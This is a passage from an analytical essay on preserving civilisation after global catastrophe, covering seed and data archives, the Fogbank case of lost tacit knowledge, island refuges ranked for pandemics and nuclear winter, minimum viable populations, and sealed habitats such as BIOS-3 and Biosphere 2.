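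The Aleppo recovery shows that the method works when a disaster is confined to one region. ICARDA had aircraft to carry the boxes, two countries willing to host it, donors who paid for years of extra work, and experienced staff who had escaped. After a global catastrophe, survivors might have none of these. They would need to know that the vault existed, sail to the Arctic, get past its doors and find people who could multiply the seeds.

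The vault is well suited to threats that seeds can survive in storage, such as a pandemic or the cold of a nuclear winter. A 1920 treaty keeps Svalbard demilitarised, which makes it a less likely target in a war. But the vault would have little protection against an intelligent actor who wanted to destroy it, because its location is public and it has no staff on site.

### Water in the tunnel

Svalbard's cold climate was one of the main reasons for putting the vault there. In October 2016, unusual warmth and heavy rain sent water into the access tunnel. When the news spread the following May, reporters described a flood in a supposedly fail-safe building.

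The seeds were never in danger. A Statsbygg spokeswoman told Popular Science (*Turns out the Svalbard seed vault is probably fine*) that the water ran about 15 metres into the roughly 100-metre tunnel and froze. Cary Fowler, who helped to create the vault, said some water had come in at the front every year. To reach the seeds, the water would have had to run down the tunnel, overwhelm two pumping stations, climb a short slope to the doors and then stay liquid at −18 °C.

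Construction had disturbed the permafrost around the entrance, and the builders expected it to freeze again, but it did not. Norway spent about €20 million on repairs and improvements, more than twice the cost of the original vault. Workers removed heat sources from the tunnel and dug drainage ditches on the mountainside, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Towards a watertight access tunnel*. They also waterproofed the tunnel with methods from the offshore oil industry and installed a new cooling system.

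NordGen says that climate change does not affect the vault and that it does not expect this to change. This seems fair for the chambers, which lie deep in the rock and about 130 metres above sea level. Fowler calculated that they would stay dry even if all the world's ice melted and the largest tsunami on record then struck. The claim is less convincing for the entrance, which Norway rebuilt partly to cope with a warmer and wetter Svalbard. The vault was meant to last for centuries but needed a major repair after ten years, which a functioning state was able to pay for.

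### Film in a coal mine

The Arctic World Archive opened in 2017 in Mine 3, which also holds the Nordic seed experiment. Piql, a Norwegian technology company, runs it as a business with the state-owned mining company Store Norske. The national archives of Brazil and Mexico were among its first customers.

Piql stores information on 35-millimetre polyester film with a silver halide coating, the light-sensitive material used in traditional black-and-white photography. A frame can show an image of a page or hold digital data as a dense pattern of tiny squares, like a QR code. The film needs no electricity, and nobody can alter it over a network.

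The best-known deposit came from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code. In July 2020 GitHub placed 186 reels in the mine, holding about 21 terabytes of data. They contain a snapshot of its active public projects from 2 February 2020. The snapshot includes the version of each project current on that date, but leaves out its history and any binary files larger than 100 kilobytes.

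GitHub gives the film a life of 500 years by industry standards, and about twice that according to simulated ageing tests. In such tests, engineers heat the material, measure how fast it decays and work out how slowly it would do so in the cold. They usually assume that the rate of decay follows the Arrhenius equation,

k = A × e^(−E/RT)

where T is the absolute temperature, E is the energy needed to set off the reaction, R is the gas constant and A depends on the material. Because T is in the exponent, a modest drop in temperature can slow decay a great deal. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures, and it does not cover a flood, a fire or a collapsing mine.

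GitHub put a guide in five languages on every reel. It can be read with a lamp and a strong magnifying glass, and it explains how to turn the patterns back into files. In practice, decoding a whole reel takes a camera and a working computer, and most of the recovered programs would be useless without a computer to run them. GitHub therefore planned a separate, human-readable collection called the Tech Tree, with works on programming, microprocessors, electronics and pre-industrial technologies. The code would mainly help a society that had lost its software but still had computers or had rebuilt them.

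### Glass plates and lunar libraries

Newer materials may last longer and hold more. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make microscopic marks inside glass. In a paper in *Nature* in February 2026, its researchers reported that they could store 4.8 terabytes in a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Five such plates could hold all the data on GitHub's 186 reels. Ageing tests on a cheaper borosilicate glass suggested that the marks would survive for more than 10,000 years. SPhotonix, a company that grew out of research at the University of Southampton, claimed in 2025 that a five-inch glass disc could hold 360 terabytes and last 13.8 billion years even at 190 °C.

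Such numbers matter less to survivors than they seem to. Glass withstands water, heat and magnetic fields better than film does, but its marks lie in hundreds of layers, and reading them takes a specialised microscope and software to interpret the images. Villagers with a magnifying glass could read some of a reel of film but none of the glass plate. It would be sensible to store the first few thousand pages for a rebuilding society less densely, in a form that people can read by eye.

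The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that places archives in space, did roughly this in its Lunar Library. The first full version held about 30 million pages, including much of Wikipedia, on 25 thin nickel discs. The top layers carried tens of thousands of tiny page images that can be read with an ordinary microscope, including instructions for decoding the digital layers below. The library travelled on the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed on the Moon in April 2019. The foundation thinks the discs probably survived, but nobody has checked. A second library was lost in January 2024, when the American lander Peregrine leaked fuel and burned up in Earth's atmosphere. Another reached the Moon that February aboard Odysseus, which tipped over on landing.

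A copy on the Moon would survive almost anything that happened on Earth, but the people who needed it could not reach it. A society able to fetch the discs would already have recovered most of the knowledge on them. The lunar libraries are better understood as memorials, or messages to whoever comes later, than as help for survivors.

### Could survivors use the knowledge?

Hanson doubts that even an accessible library would do much for the hundred survivors he has in mind. In a passage that Beckstead quotes, he likens stocking a refuge with modern goods to the way charities in rich countries often send unsuitable medicines, books and computers to poor ones. Machines would soon break down, and "books would impart knowledge that had little practical application." A group that needs nearly everyone to find food could not use instructions for a steelworks.

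The objection depends heavily on the number of survivors. Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that a social collapse would leave more than one person in 10,000 alive. That would be more than 800,000 of today's eight billion people, with most of the world's houses, farms, mines and warehouses to use. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in 2023 that even if 99.9 per cent of people died, fertile regions might still contain clusters large enough to recover. Groups of that size could include specialists able to use books. Hanson's point holds for the worst cases, in which a refuge would matter most.

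A second objection applies to groups of any size. Much practical skill is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words, and they learn it by working beside someone who already has it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The American weapon designers they interviewed described a craft that rested on judgement and took years to acquire. Computer models left out important physics, and designers needed experience of real tests to know when to trust them. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but both countries still needed years of difficult work to build their own bombs. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing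 nuclear weapons, the knowledge could in an important sense be lost, and later designers would have to reinvent it.

The United States later also lost the recipe for a secret material in the W76 nuclear warhead, code-named Fogbank. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1989. When the government needed more about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers rebuilt the process from what they had, but the product was not right. According to an account from Los Alamos, the old raw material had contained an essential impurity that modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role.

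Genebanks have the same problem on a smaller scale. If somebody dries or seals a seed sample badly, nobody may notice until years later, when a colleague sows the seeds and none of them grow.

These cases show that instructions alone may not be enough, though they do help. The Soviet Union, Britain and the Fogbank engineers all succeeded in the end, and written information saved them from starting from scratch. They also had large industrial economies behind them, which survivors would not have. But both examples come from the most exacting kind of manufacturing, and making soap, lime or charcoal leaves much more room for error.

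Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist, starts from roughly this point in *The Knowledge* (2014), an attempt at a manual for rebuilding. He argues that a short guide should not record everything but give the principles from which readers could work out the rest, along with shortcuts past the long delays of history. Germ theory is a good example, because a community that knows why to wash its hands and keep sewage out of its wells can benefit at once, without any industry. The wheelbarrow is another, since earlier societies had the materials for it long before anyone thought of it. Dartnell also assumes that survivors could live for a while off what was left behind as they learned. His case is strongest for knowledge that is simple once pointed out, and weakest for the kind needed to make something like Fogbank.

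Survivors would also lack easy coal and oil, which earlier generations have used up. Jebari and Hanson disagree about how much this matters. Dartnell wrote in a 2015 essay for *Aeon* that a second industrial revolution without fossil fuels might be possible but would be much harder. Water and wind can supply mechanical power and electricity, but making steel, glass, cement and fertiliser takes a great deal of heat. Charcoal can provide some of it, and Brazil still makes iron that way, though growing the wood takes land that could be farmed. The best places to try would have fast rivers and large forests. Unlike their ancestors, survivors could salvage refined metal from ruined cities.

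Beckstead also discusses a different doubt, raised by the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Mokyr argues that industrial technology arose from particular habits around science and industry, which might never have developed anywhere if they had not developed in Europe. If so, a community of subsistence farmers could flourish for thousands of years without building a steam engine. This gives some reason to preserve a scientific culture as well as its results, and a refuge or a large surviving town might do that better than a vault. Beckstead adds that even people brought up in such a culture might not rebuild an advanced civilisation. Their chances are hard to estimate because industry has arisen independently only once, and every later country could copy, trade with or hire people from those that already had it.

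## Islands and isolated peoples

A large community that survived a catastrophe with its schools and workshops intact would preserve practical skills better than any archive, because its people would still be using those skills. Some island nations might already be such refuges. Matt Boyd, a New Zealand researcher on catastrophic risk, and Nick Wilson, a public health physician at the University of Otago, have tried to identify them.

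### Ranking the islands

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 sovereign states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They described each in nine areas, including its location, population and resources. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland looked most promising. They set the population threshold because they wanted to find places that could rebuild a technological society. Wilson accepted that smaller islands might well survive too, according to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020).

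A later ranking used 14 factors, including education, military capability and health security. Newswise lists its top five as Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba. In 2020, Boyd and Wilson did little to explore how quickly each country could close its borders, or whether part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might make a better refuge than the whole.

In 2022 Boyd and Wilson turned to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight for years. They took estimates of each country's food production, reduced them by percentages from a published climate and crop model, and ruled out any island that fell below 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. In the worst case, an all-out war between NATO and Russia would produce 150 million tonnes of soot. China, France,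 Russia and the United States would each lose at least 97 per cent of their food calories, and only five of the 38 island nations in the model would stay above the threshold.

| Country | Production in 2013 (kcal per person per day) | Production in the worst case | Extra people it could then feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
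| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | None |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | None |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | None |

These figures come from a preprint, and Boyd and Wilson say that peer review changed some numbers but not the conclusions. The amount of soot is much less certain. One estimate is that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 million tonnes, with a plausible range of 14 to 66 million. In the model's 27-million-tonne scenario, all eight countries in the table could still feed themselves.

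Boyd and Wilson then compared these eight on 13 indicators, including energy, infrastructure, political stability and manufacturing, and averaged each country's ranks. Australia came first (2.1), followed by New Zealand (2.5) and Iceland (2.8). The method is rough because it gives the share of people who use the internet as much weight as the food supply. There are also weaknesses that some indicators don't measure. Australia produces 3.2 times as much energy as it uses, largely because it exports coal and gas, but it imports most of its refined oil. At the end of October 2026 it had enough diesel for 34 days, according to Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026).

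Australia might also be a target in a nuclear war because of its alliance with the United States and the joint intelligence station at Pine Gap. Several of the other islands have large volcanoes. When a reader raised this, Boyd replied that the world should prepare at least two islands, in different hemispheres. A second island would help if an attack or eruption disabled the first, but both could still run out of imported fuel at the same time.

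### New Zealand without trade

New Zealand's reputation as a refuge has attracted wealthy foreign buyers. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that it was hard to see why the country would not get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree, for reasons largely unrelated to farmland.

New Zealand's food exports contain almost four times as much energy as its people eat. Most of that is dairy produce, however, which depends on daily milk collections, large factories and imported supplies. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, therefore looked for hardy crops that need less processing. They used linear programming to find the smallest area of land that could feed everyone:

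minimise Σ xᵢ, subject to Σ eᵢyᵢxᵢ ≥ E and Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ ≥ P

Here xᵢ is the number of hectares of crop i and yᵢ is its yield. Each kilogram of the crop provides eᵢ of energy and pᵢ of protein. E and P are the nation's energy and protein requirements, based on what New Zealanders eat now (8,686 kilojoules and 81 grams per person per day).

The best crop mix was 97 per cent wheat and 3 per cent carrots. A hectare of New Zealand wheat yields about 9.9 tonnes, enough energy to feed 44 people for a year. In a normal climate, 116,000 hectares of the two crops would feed all 5.1 million people, using 19 per cent of the country's cropland. If a nuclear winter cut yields by 61 per cent, the area needed would rise to about 297,000 hectares (116,000 / 0.39), or 48 per cent of the cropland.

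New Zealand has the land to grow more wheat but currently grows only 43,500 hectares. All its frost-resistant crops would provide 74 per cent of the population's food energy in a normal climate and 29 per cent in the worst case. Farmers would need to plant almost seven times as much wheat, and they might not have the seed. Livestock could make up part of the shortfall, because the main pasture grasses also tolerate frost. The calculation does not account for waste or vitamins. In the far south, a fall of 3 °C might stop grain from ripening.

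Tractors and trucks also need diesel. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in April 2022 and buys most of its fuel from Singapore, South Korea and Japan, whose refineries depend on crude oil from even further away. In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024) estimated the minimum diesel needed to feed the country on a single staple.

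| Staple | Normal climate, 20 km round trips (million litres a year) | Worst nuclear winter, 100 km round trips (million litres a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| Potatoes | 12.3 | 37.5 |
| Dairy | 38.7 | 107.6 |

New Zealand burns 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year, so even the larger figure for wheat is only 0.4 per cent of normal use. The government planned to make fuel companies hold a 21-day reserve, which would be 213 million litres. That could supply wheat farming until the diesel degraded, usually after six months to two years, but only if the authorities stopped almost everyone else from using it. Hospitals, ambulances and the power network would also need some of it.

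After that, farmers could run machinery on biodiesel from canola. Boyd and colleagues estimate that wheat farming would need between 4,600 and 35,000 hectares of canola, compared with about 710 hectares in 2020. One existing cooking-oil plant could process roughly enough seed, but the country would also need a way to turn the oil into fuel.

Growing food close to cities would also save fuel. A study of Palmerston North, a city of 91,000 people, found that land within about a kilometre could supply 80 per cent of its food (Scoop, *Researchers ask how we could survive a nuclear war in Palmerston North*). Biofuel from 9 per cent of the crop could power the farm machinery (RNZ, 2025). On this evidence, New Zealand could probably feed itself on very little fuel if it prepared beforehand.

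Machine parts are a harder problem. Boyd and Wilson list valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber, fertiliser and electronics among the imports that would stop, and note that New Zealand often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Some major banks keep important data on computers overseas. One failure could cause others, for example if a broken part cut the electricity to a water pump. Boyd and Wilson fear that the country could decline to something like eighteenth-century farming. This is a judgement, not a model's output, and it may underestimate how long people could keep some machines going by stripping others for parts.

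Medicines have received less attention. Wilson and colleagues mention that farmers might switch to growing poppies for morphine if imports ended. No ordinary crop could replace insulin, however.

A fuel crisis in 2026 tested a small part of this. Conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and in March New Zealand's Cabinet considered accepting fuel made to Australian specifications, according to *Options for mitigating fuel shortages*, a briefing by the country's business ministry, MBIE. Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026) reported that the government opened a reserve of about 90 million litres of diesel at Marsden Point in July, just over three months after approving the money. It later extended the arrangement to August 2027. The reserve covers roughly nine days of normal use, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand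 extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026), so it can help if a shipment is late but not if shipping stops.

Boyd said in Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story* that the foreign ministry had modelled this kind of crisis in July 2025. He blamed institutions rather than a lack of foresight, and called for a public register of national vulnerabilities and an independent commissioner for catastrophic risk.

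### Closing the border

There is better evidence that islands can keep out a disease than that they could live without trade. In 1918, as pandemic influenza spread across the Pacific, American Samoa's governor imposed a strict quarantine on ships. Nobody there died of the disease, and nobody died of it in New Caledonia either, as Turchin and Green note in their survey of island refuges. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which New Zealand then controlled, a ship from Auckland landed sick passengers and about a fifth of the population died.

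Almost a century later, Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?*, weighed the costs and benefits of doing this again. They found that New Zealand would gain overall from a rapid and complete closure in some very severe pandemics, despite the harm to tourism and trade. Less than three years later, the country shut its border to almost all foreigners in response to COVID-19.

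In *Pandemic Refuges* (2022), Baum and Adams collected the results for several places as of 18 January 2022. The table gives official figures per 100,000 people. Boyd and Wilson later ranked all the island nations in the table among the ten best candidates.

| Place | Reported cases | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.1 |
| Australia as a whole | 5,590 | 10.6 |
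| Iceland | 13,724 | 12.1 |
| Japan | 1,505 | 14.6 |
| Cuba | 8,822 | 73.6 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7,217 | 228 |
| United States | 19,553 | 255 |

Trinidad and Tobago's death rate was about 200 times New Zealand's and not far below that of the United States, so being an island was not enough to keep deaths low. The two places with the fewest cases were not islands, although one of them, Western Australia, is nearly as remote as an island because a desert separates it from the rest of the country.

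China's success is more surprising, because the pandemic began there and it has land borders with 14 countries. Its government relied on mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. After two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 residents. China probably missed many cases, but an independent estimate of its deaths was also very low. Baum and Adams attribute part of the result to authoritarian government, though Western Australia, a democracy, did about as well. Boyd and Wilson's analysis found that democracy strongly predicted fewer COVID-19 deaths among island nations.

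Neither place cut itself off completely. Western Australia kept exporting iron ore and other minerals, and in 2019–20 it was the only Australian state whose economy grew. China also traded extensively throughout. Baum and Adams call such places "open" refuges, as opposed to "closed" ones that allow no contact with the outside. An open refuge can keep supplying the rest of the world, which might matter more for civilisation's survival than perfect isolation would.

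The more infectious Omicron variant made this much harder. Western Australia let it in and reopened in March 2022, after most people had been vaccinated. China kept its zero-COVID policy, with a lockdown in Shanghai so strict that it caused food shortages, but abandoned it that December. Baum and Adams suspected that only a closed refuge could keep out a pathogen as infectious as Omicron.

COVID-19 was also fairly mild compared with the pandemics for which people propose refuges. When Baum and Adams wrote, it had killed about 1.9 per cent of people with confirmed infections, compared with 11 per cent for SARS in 2003. A deadlier disease would give governments more reason to keep their borders shut. But it could also stop factories, refineries and ports elsewhere, and a country that had planned to keep trading might then face the shortages that worry Boyd and Wilson. The closures of 2020 to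 2022 are good evidence that a country can keep a virus out while the rest of the world still functions.

### Submarine crews and peoples who avoid contact

Much smaller groups might survive a catastrophe too. Beckstead points to the crews of nuclear submarines. American submarines typically carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and the United States had 59 in 2014. A crew already at sea might avoid a pandemic's first wave or the worst of the fallout from a nuclear war. But 90 days is short compared with a long pandemic or a nuclear winter, and the crew would eventually need a safe harbour. Turchin and Green propose preparing a remote island for this purpose.

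Beckstead also cites Survival International, a campaign group for indigenous peoples, which estimates that more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples prefer to be left alone. Most have met outsiders at some point, so some anthropologists object to the word "uncontacted". Many are isolated enough to lack resistance to common diseases, and they know how to live without modern technology. Turchin and Green cite the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed and might live much as they do now if everyone else disappeared.

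Beckstead finds it hard to imagine a catastrophe that would kill all these peoples but spare the occupants of a purpose-built refuge, so he concludes that a new refuge would add less than it seems to. If ten isolated groups each had an even chance of surviving, independently of one another, all ten would die in about one in a thousand such catastrophes (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). An eleventh group with the same chance would therefore save humanity in only about one in two thousand.

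As with backup generators, the weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that refuges would fail independently. Beckstead himself mentions that an attacker could spray a pathogen from aircraft over remote settlements, or engineer one that animals carried. People with no resistance to ordinary diseases might do especially badly. Hunter-gatherers could also starve if sunlight dimmed for years, although their ancestors lived through the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago. A new refuge would be most valuable if it could withstand a threat to all the existing ones, which another remote village probably could not.

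Even if isolated peoples survived, they might never rebuild an industrial society, so Beckstead allows that a refuge could still matter. A large island that kept its industry would reduce that danger, so isolated peoples and island nations protect against different risks.

### How many people would be enough?

Any plan that relies on a small group assumes some minimum viable population, the smallest number of people who could sustain themselves over many generations. Turchin and Green give a range of 50 in the short term to 500 in the long term, and think 100 to 1,000 would be the best population for an island refuge. Their figures come from conservation biology. They depend on the rate at which a small population loses genetic diversity, which in the simplest model leaves a share

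(1 − 1/(2N))^t

after t generations. With N = 50, the group loses 1 per cent of its diversity in each generation and about 18 per cent over 20 generations. With N = 500, it loses only 2 per cent over the same period. The lower figure is meant to limit the harm from inbreeding, and the higher one to preserve enough variation for the population to adapt. The biologist Richard Frankham and colleagues, whose 2014 paper Turchin and Green cite, actually recommended doubling both.

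N is the "effective" population, which is usually smaller than the number of people. For a group of m men and f women who don't differ in any other way that matters, N = 4mf/(m + f). A submarine crew of 90 men and 10 women would have an effective population of 36. Beckstead raises the same concern about government bunkers. The United States originally built one of them for men only.

Hanson's figure of 100 rests partly on estimates of how many people first settled Polynesia and the Americas. Researchers infer such numbers from the DNA of living descendants, so they too are estimates of effective population, and the real groups may have been larger. The estimates also come only from settlements that succeeded, because groups of the same size that died out left no descendants to study. And the founders arrived in places with plenty of food and had skills suited to living there, which might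 not be true of office workers emerging from a shelter into a damaged environment.

All these estimates concern biological survival. Keeping an industrial economy going would take far more people, and nobody has a good estimate of how many. Boyd and Wilson used their threshold of 250,000 to choose countries to compare, not to estimate the workforce that industry needs. New Zealand, with five million people, depends on other countries for lubricating oil, tyre rubber and semiconductors, so making everything at home would probably require a much larger population.

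## Sealed habitats from BIOS-3 to Lunar Palace

People in a refuge isolated from the surface, the kind that Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra recommend, could not rely on outside air or sunlight as people on a remote island could. They would have to renew their own air and water, and grow or store all their food. Since the 1960s, Soviet, American, Japanese and Chinese researchers have sealed volunteers into habitats designed to do this, mostly to prepare for bases on the Moon and Mars. The longest runs lasted one to two years, and all of them used electricity from outside.

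### One person's daily balance

If a person's weight is steady, everything that enters the body eventually leaves it. *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions* (Ewert and Stromgren, 2019) gives the daily inputs and outputs for an 82-kilogram astronaut who exercises 90 minutes a day.

| Going in | kg per day | Coming out | kg per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.89 | Carbon dioxide | 1.08 |
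| Drinking water | 2.79 | Water vapour from breath and skin | 2.53 |
| Water added to dried food | 0.50 | Liquid sweat | 0.51 |
| Food | 1.56 | Urine | 1.46 |
| | | Faeces and other losses | 0.16 |
| **Total** | **5.74** | **Total** | **5.74** |

Washing takes far more water than drinking. A 1990 NASA table in the National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* lists a daily allowance of 31 kilograms of supplies per person, most of it for laundry, showers and dishes.

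Plants can reverse much of this flow. In simplified form, photosynthesis is

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

where CH₂O stands for carbohydrate. People who eat the carbohydrate run the reaction backwards, so crops that grow exactly one person's food should also absorb that person's carbon dioxide and supply the oxygen. But people cannot eat the whole plant. Even in a good wheat crop, more than half of the dry mass is straw, roots and husks. Growing these parts takes up carbon dioxide too, and the habitat gets it back only if someone burns them or lets them rot.

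Crops need much less space to supply a person's oxygen than to supply their food. Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky (1997), in *Bios-3*, estimate that 13 square metres of brightly lit crops can renew one person's air and water but provide only 35 per cent of the food. Growing all the food would take 56 square metres. De Micco, Amitrano and colleagues (2023), in *Plant and microbial science and technology as cornerstones*, estimate 40 to 50 square metres for this.

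Engineers measure the result as closure, the share of its needs that a habitat regenerates inside itself. By mass, this is

closure = 1 − (supplies brought in) / (supplies needed without recycling)

Each person in BIOS-3, a Soviet habitat, would have needed 13,074 grams of supplies a day without recycling but needed 598 with it. Its closure was therefore 1 − 598/13,074, or about 95 per cent.

BIOS-3 was less independent than this suggests. Water and oxygen made up 93 per cent of the total, so a habitat that recycled both perfectly but grew no food would have scored 93 per cent. Its crew would have needed about 960 grams of supplies a day. The crops in BIOS-3 reduced that by only about 360 grams, because they needed 350 grams of fertiliser. For a stay of a few years, storing food might be better than growing it if the refuge has another way to renew its air and water.

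### Recycling without crops

The International Space Station uses machines to renew most of its air and water. It recycles about 98 per cent of its water, including moisture from the crew's breath, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026). It makes oxygen by splitting water with electricity, and beads of zeolite, a porous mineral, remove carbon dioxide from the air.

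Some of the oxygen in that carbon dioxide is recoverable. A device called a Sabatier reactor combined it with the hydrogen left over from splitting water:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

The station kept the water and vented the methane. Making one molecule of oxygen yields two molecules of hydrogen, but the reactor needed four to process each molecule of carbon dioxide. It could therefore process only about half of the carbon dioxide the crew breathed out. After about seven years, the catalyst became contaminated and the reactor stopped. The station now vents its carbon dioxide into space.

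The International Space Station has had people aboard continuously since 2000, which is good evidence that machines can keep air and water clean for decades with regular resupply. Eight or nine cargo flights a year bring spare parts from Earth, along with clothing, medicines and all the staple food.

### BIOS-3 in Krasnoyarsk

In 1965 Soviet scientists in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk connected a sealed chamber to a tank of *Chlorella*, a green alga, which renewed the air for one person. Algae are hardy, and a few surviving cells can restore a culture, but they make poor food. *Chlorella* has almost no carbohydrate, and eating large amounts of it made people and test animals ill, so the scientists added wheat and vegetables.

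They finished BIOS-3 in 1972. It was an underground steel box measuring 14 by 9 metres and 2.5 metres high, with living quarters and three rooms for growing plants or algae. Salisbury and colleagues describe three full-scale runs. (The Institute of Biophysics, which ran the project, counts ten crewed closures.)

The first BIOS-3 run lasted six months in the winter of 1972–73, with three people inside at any time. In its first two months, crops supplied all the oxygen but only a fifth of the calories. The second run, in 1976–77, lasted four months and began with three men, one of whom left early. In the third, in 1983–84, two men spent five months inside with 63 square metres of crops. They grew about three-quarters of their food by dry weight, and the rest was mainly dried meat that came in through an airlock once a month.

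The air in BIOS-3 stayed breathable but was high in carbon dioxide. A 2025 study, *Modeling of Gas Exchange in the BIOS‑3 Closed Ecosystem*, puts the concentration in the living quarters at 1 to 2 per cent. NASA's current limit is about 0.4 per cent, because astronauts have reported headaches and lethargy at higher levels.

During the second run, traces of nickel, chromium, aluminium and lead in the plants and the water that fed them rose to 10 to 20 times their starting levels. The metals came from solder, new steel and a filter. They never reached harmful levels, and the engineers replaced those parts before the third run. Microbes were harder to control. Some kinds multiplied more than a thousandfold when the crops were sick, so the crew stopped washing linen, brought in clean sheets and wore gauze masks among the plants. The microbial populations then fluctuated less but never stabilised.

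Some crops also yielded too little. Potatoes need darkness to form tubers, but the lamps stayed on day and night, and the two men harvested 22 grams of potatoes a day when their diet required 250.

Nobody fell ill, and the crew's weights stayed within a kilogram of their starting values. Gitelson and Lisovsky helped run the project, so they were partly judging their own work, but they had months of medical monitoring to draw on. They also concluded that such a habitat can never be completely closed, because some material always ends up in a form that the system cannot reuse, such as the minerals in ash and dried faeces. Recovering these "deadlock substances", as they called them, takes extra equipment and chemicals.

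BIOS-3 drew about 400 kilowatts from a hydroelectric plant, and river water carried away the heat. Very little of that power reached the plants as usable light, but modern LEDs are much more efficient. Salisbury and colleagues estimate that growing all of one person's food requires 8.5 kilowatts of light, which would take about 17 kilowatts of electricity if the lamps were 50 per cent efficient. Jebari's proposed shelter for 150 people would then need roughly 2.5 megawatts for lighting and 8,400 square metres of crops, slightly more than a football pitch. The small reactor in his plan could supply that much power, but the occupants would have to keep it running and get rid of the heat.

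### The missing oxygen in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 was far larger and more ambitious. Its builders used private money to put up a $150 million glass and steel complex covering 1.2 hectares of the Arizona desert. They stocked it with about 3,800 species in a miniature rainforest, savanna, desert, marsh and ocean, plus a farm. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years.

Oxygen began to fall soon afterwards, from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent over sixteen months, equivalent to an altitude of around 4,000 metres. The crew grew exhausted and woke at night gasping for breath. A textbook from Macmillan reports that some 7 tonnes of oxygen disappeared in a few months. The crew could not have breathed that much, because eight people using 0.89 kilograms a day each would take more than two and a half years to consume it.

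Microbes had consumed most of the missing oxygen as they broke down organic matter in the soil, which the builders had chosen to be rich in compost so that the farm would be fertile. Photosynthesis could not keep up because the plants were still young and the structure blocked much of the sunlight.

This explained the lost oxygen but raised another puzzle. Decay produces about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses, so carbon dioxide should have risen almost as much as oxygen fell. It did not. Researchers from Columbia University found the missing gas in the building's bare concrete, where it had reacted with calcium hydroxide:

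CO₂ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

The calcium carbonate trapped oxygen that plants could otherwise have released again. The concrete may also have protected the crew, because without it carbon dioxide could have risen towards 7 per cent, and safety authorities regard 4 per cent as dangerous to life. Faster plant growth would have absorbed some of the gas, but nobody knows how much.

In January 1993 the project's managers began pumping in oxygen, and they added more that August. A crew in a real refuge with no outside supply would have had to leave or find a way to stop the decay.

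Biosphere 2's size helps to explain why the trouble came on so fast. Mark Nelson, a member of the crew, points out that even with about 180,000 cubic metres of air, it was tiny compared with the Earth. The Earth's atmosphere and oceans hold far more carbon and oxygen than living things exchange in a year, so an imbalance takes a long time to matter. In Biosphere 2, carbon passed through the whole cycle in about three days.

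The farm also fell short. It covered roughly 2,000 square metres, or 250 per person, several times the area that BIOS-3's designers thought sufficient under bright lamps. It relied on filtered sunlight during two unusually cloudy winters, and pests attacked the crops. The crew grew a little over 80 per cent of their food and took the rest from stocks they had not grown inside. They were hungry for most of the first year and lost about 10 kilograms each.

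By the middle of the mission, the crew had split into two groups of four who barely spoke outside work. They disagreed, among other things, about whether to bring in food and accept more direction from outside scientists, or to keep the doors shut as the managers wished. Both groups kept doing the work that kept everyone alive, which is mildly encouraging, though they knew when they would leave.

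Before the second mission, workers sealed the concrete. Seven people entered in March 1994 for a planned ten months, grew all their own food and needed no extra oxygen. The mission ended after six months because of a fight for control of the company. In April the main investor removed the managers, and a few days later two members of the first crew opened the doors from outside and broke several panes of glass, saying they feared for the safety of the people inside. The second mission suggests that the first one's technical faults could be fixed, but it was too short to prove it.

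### A year in Lunar Palace 1

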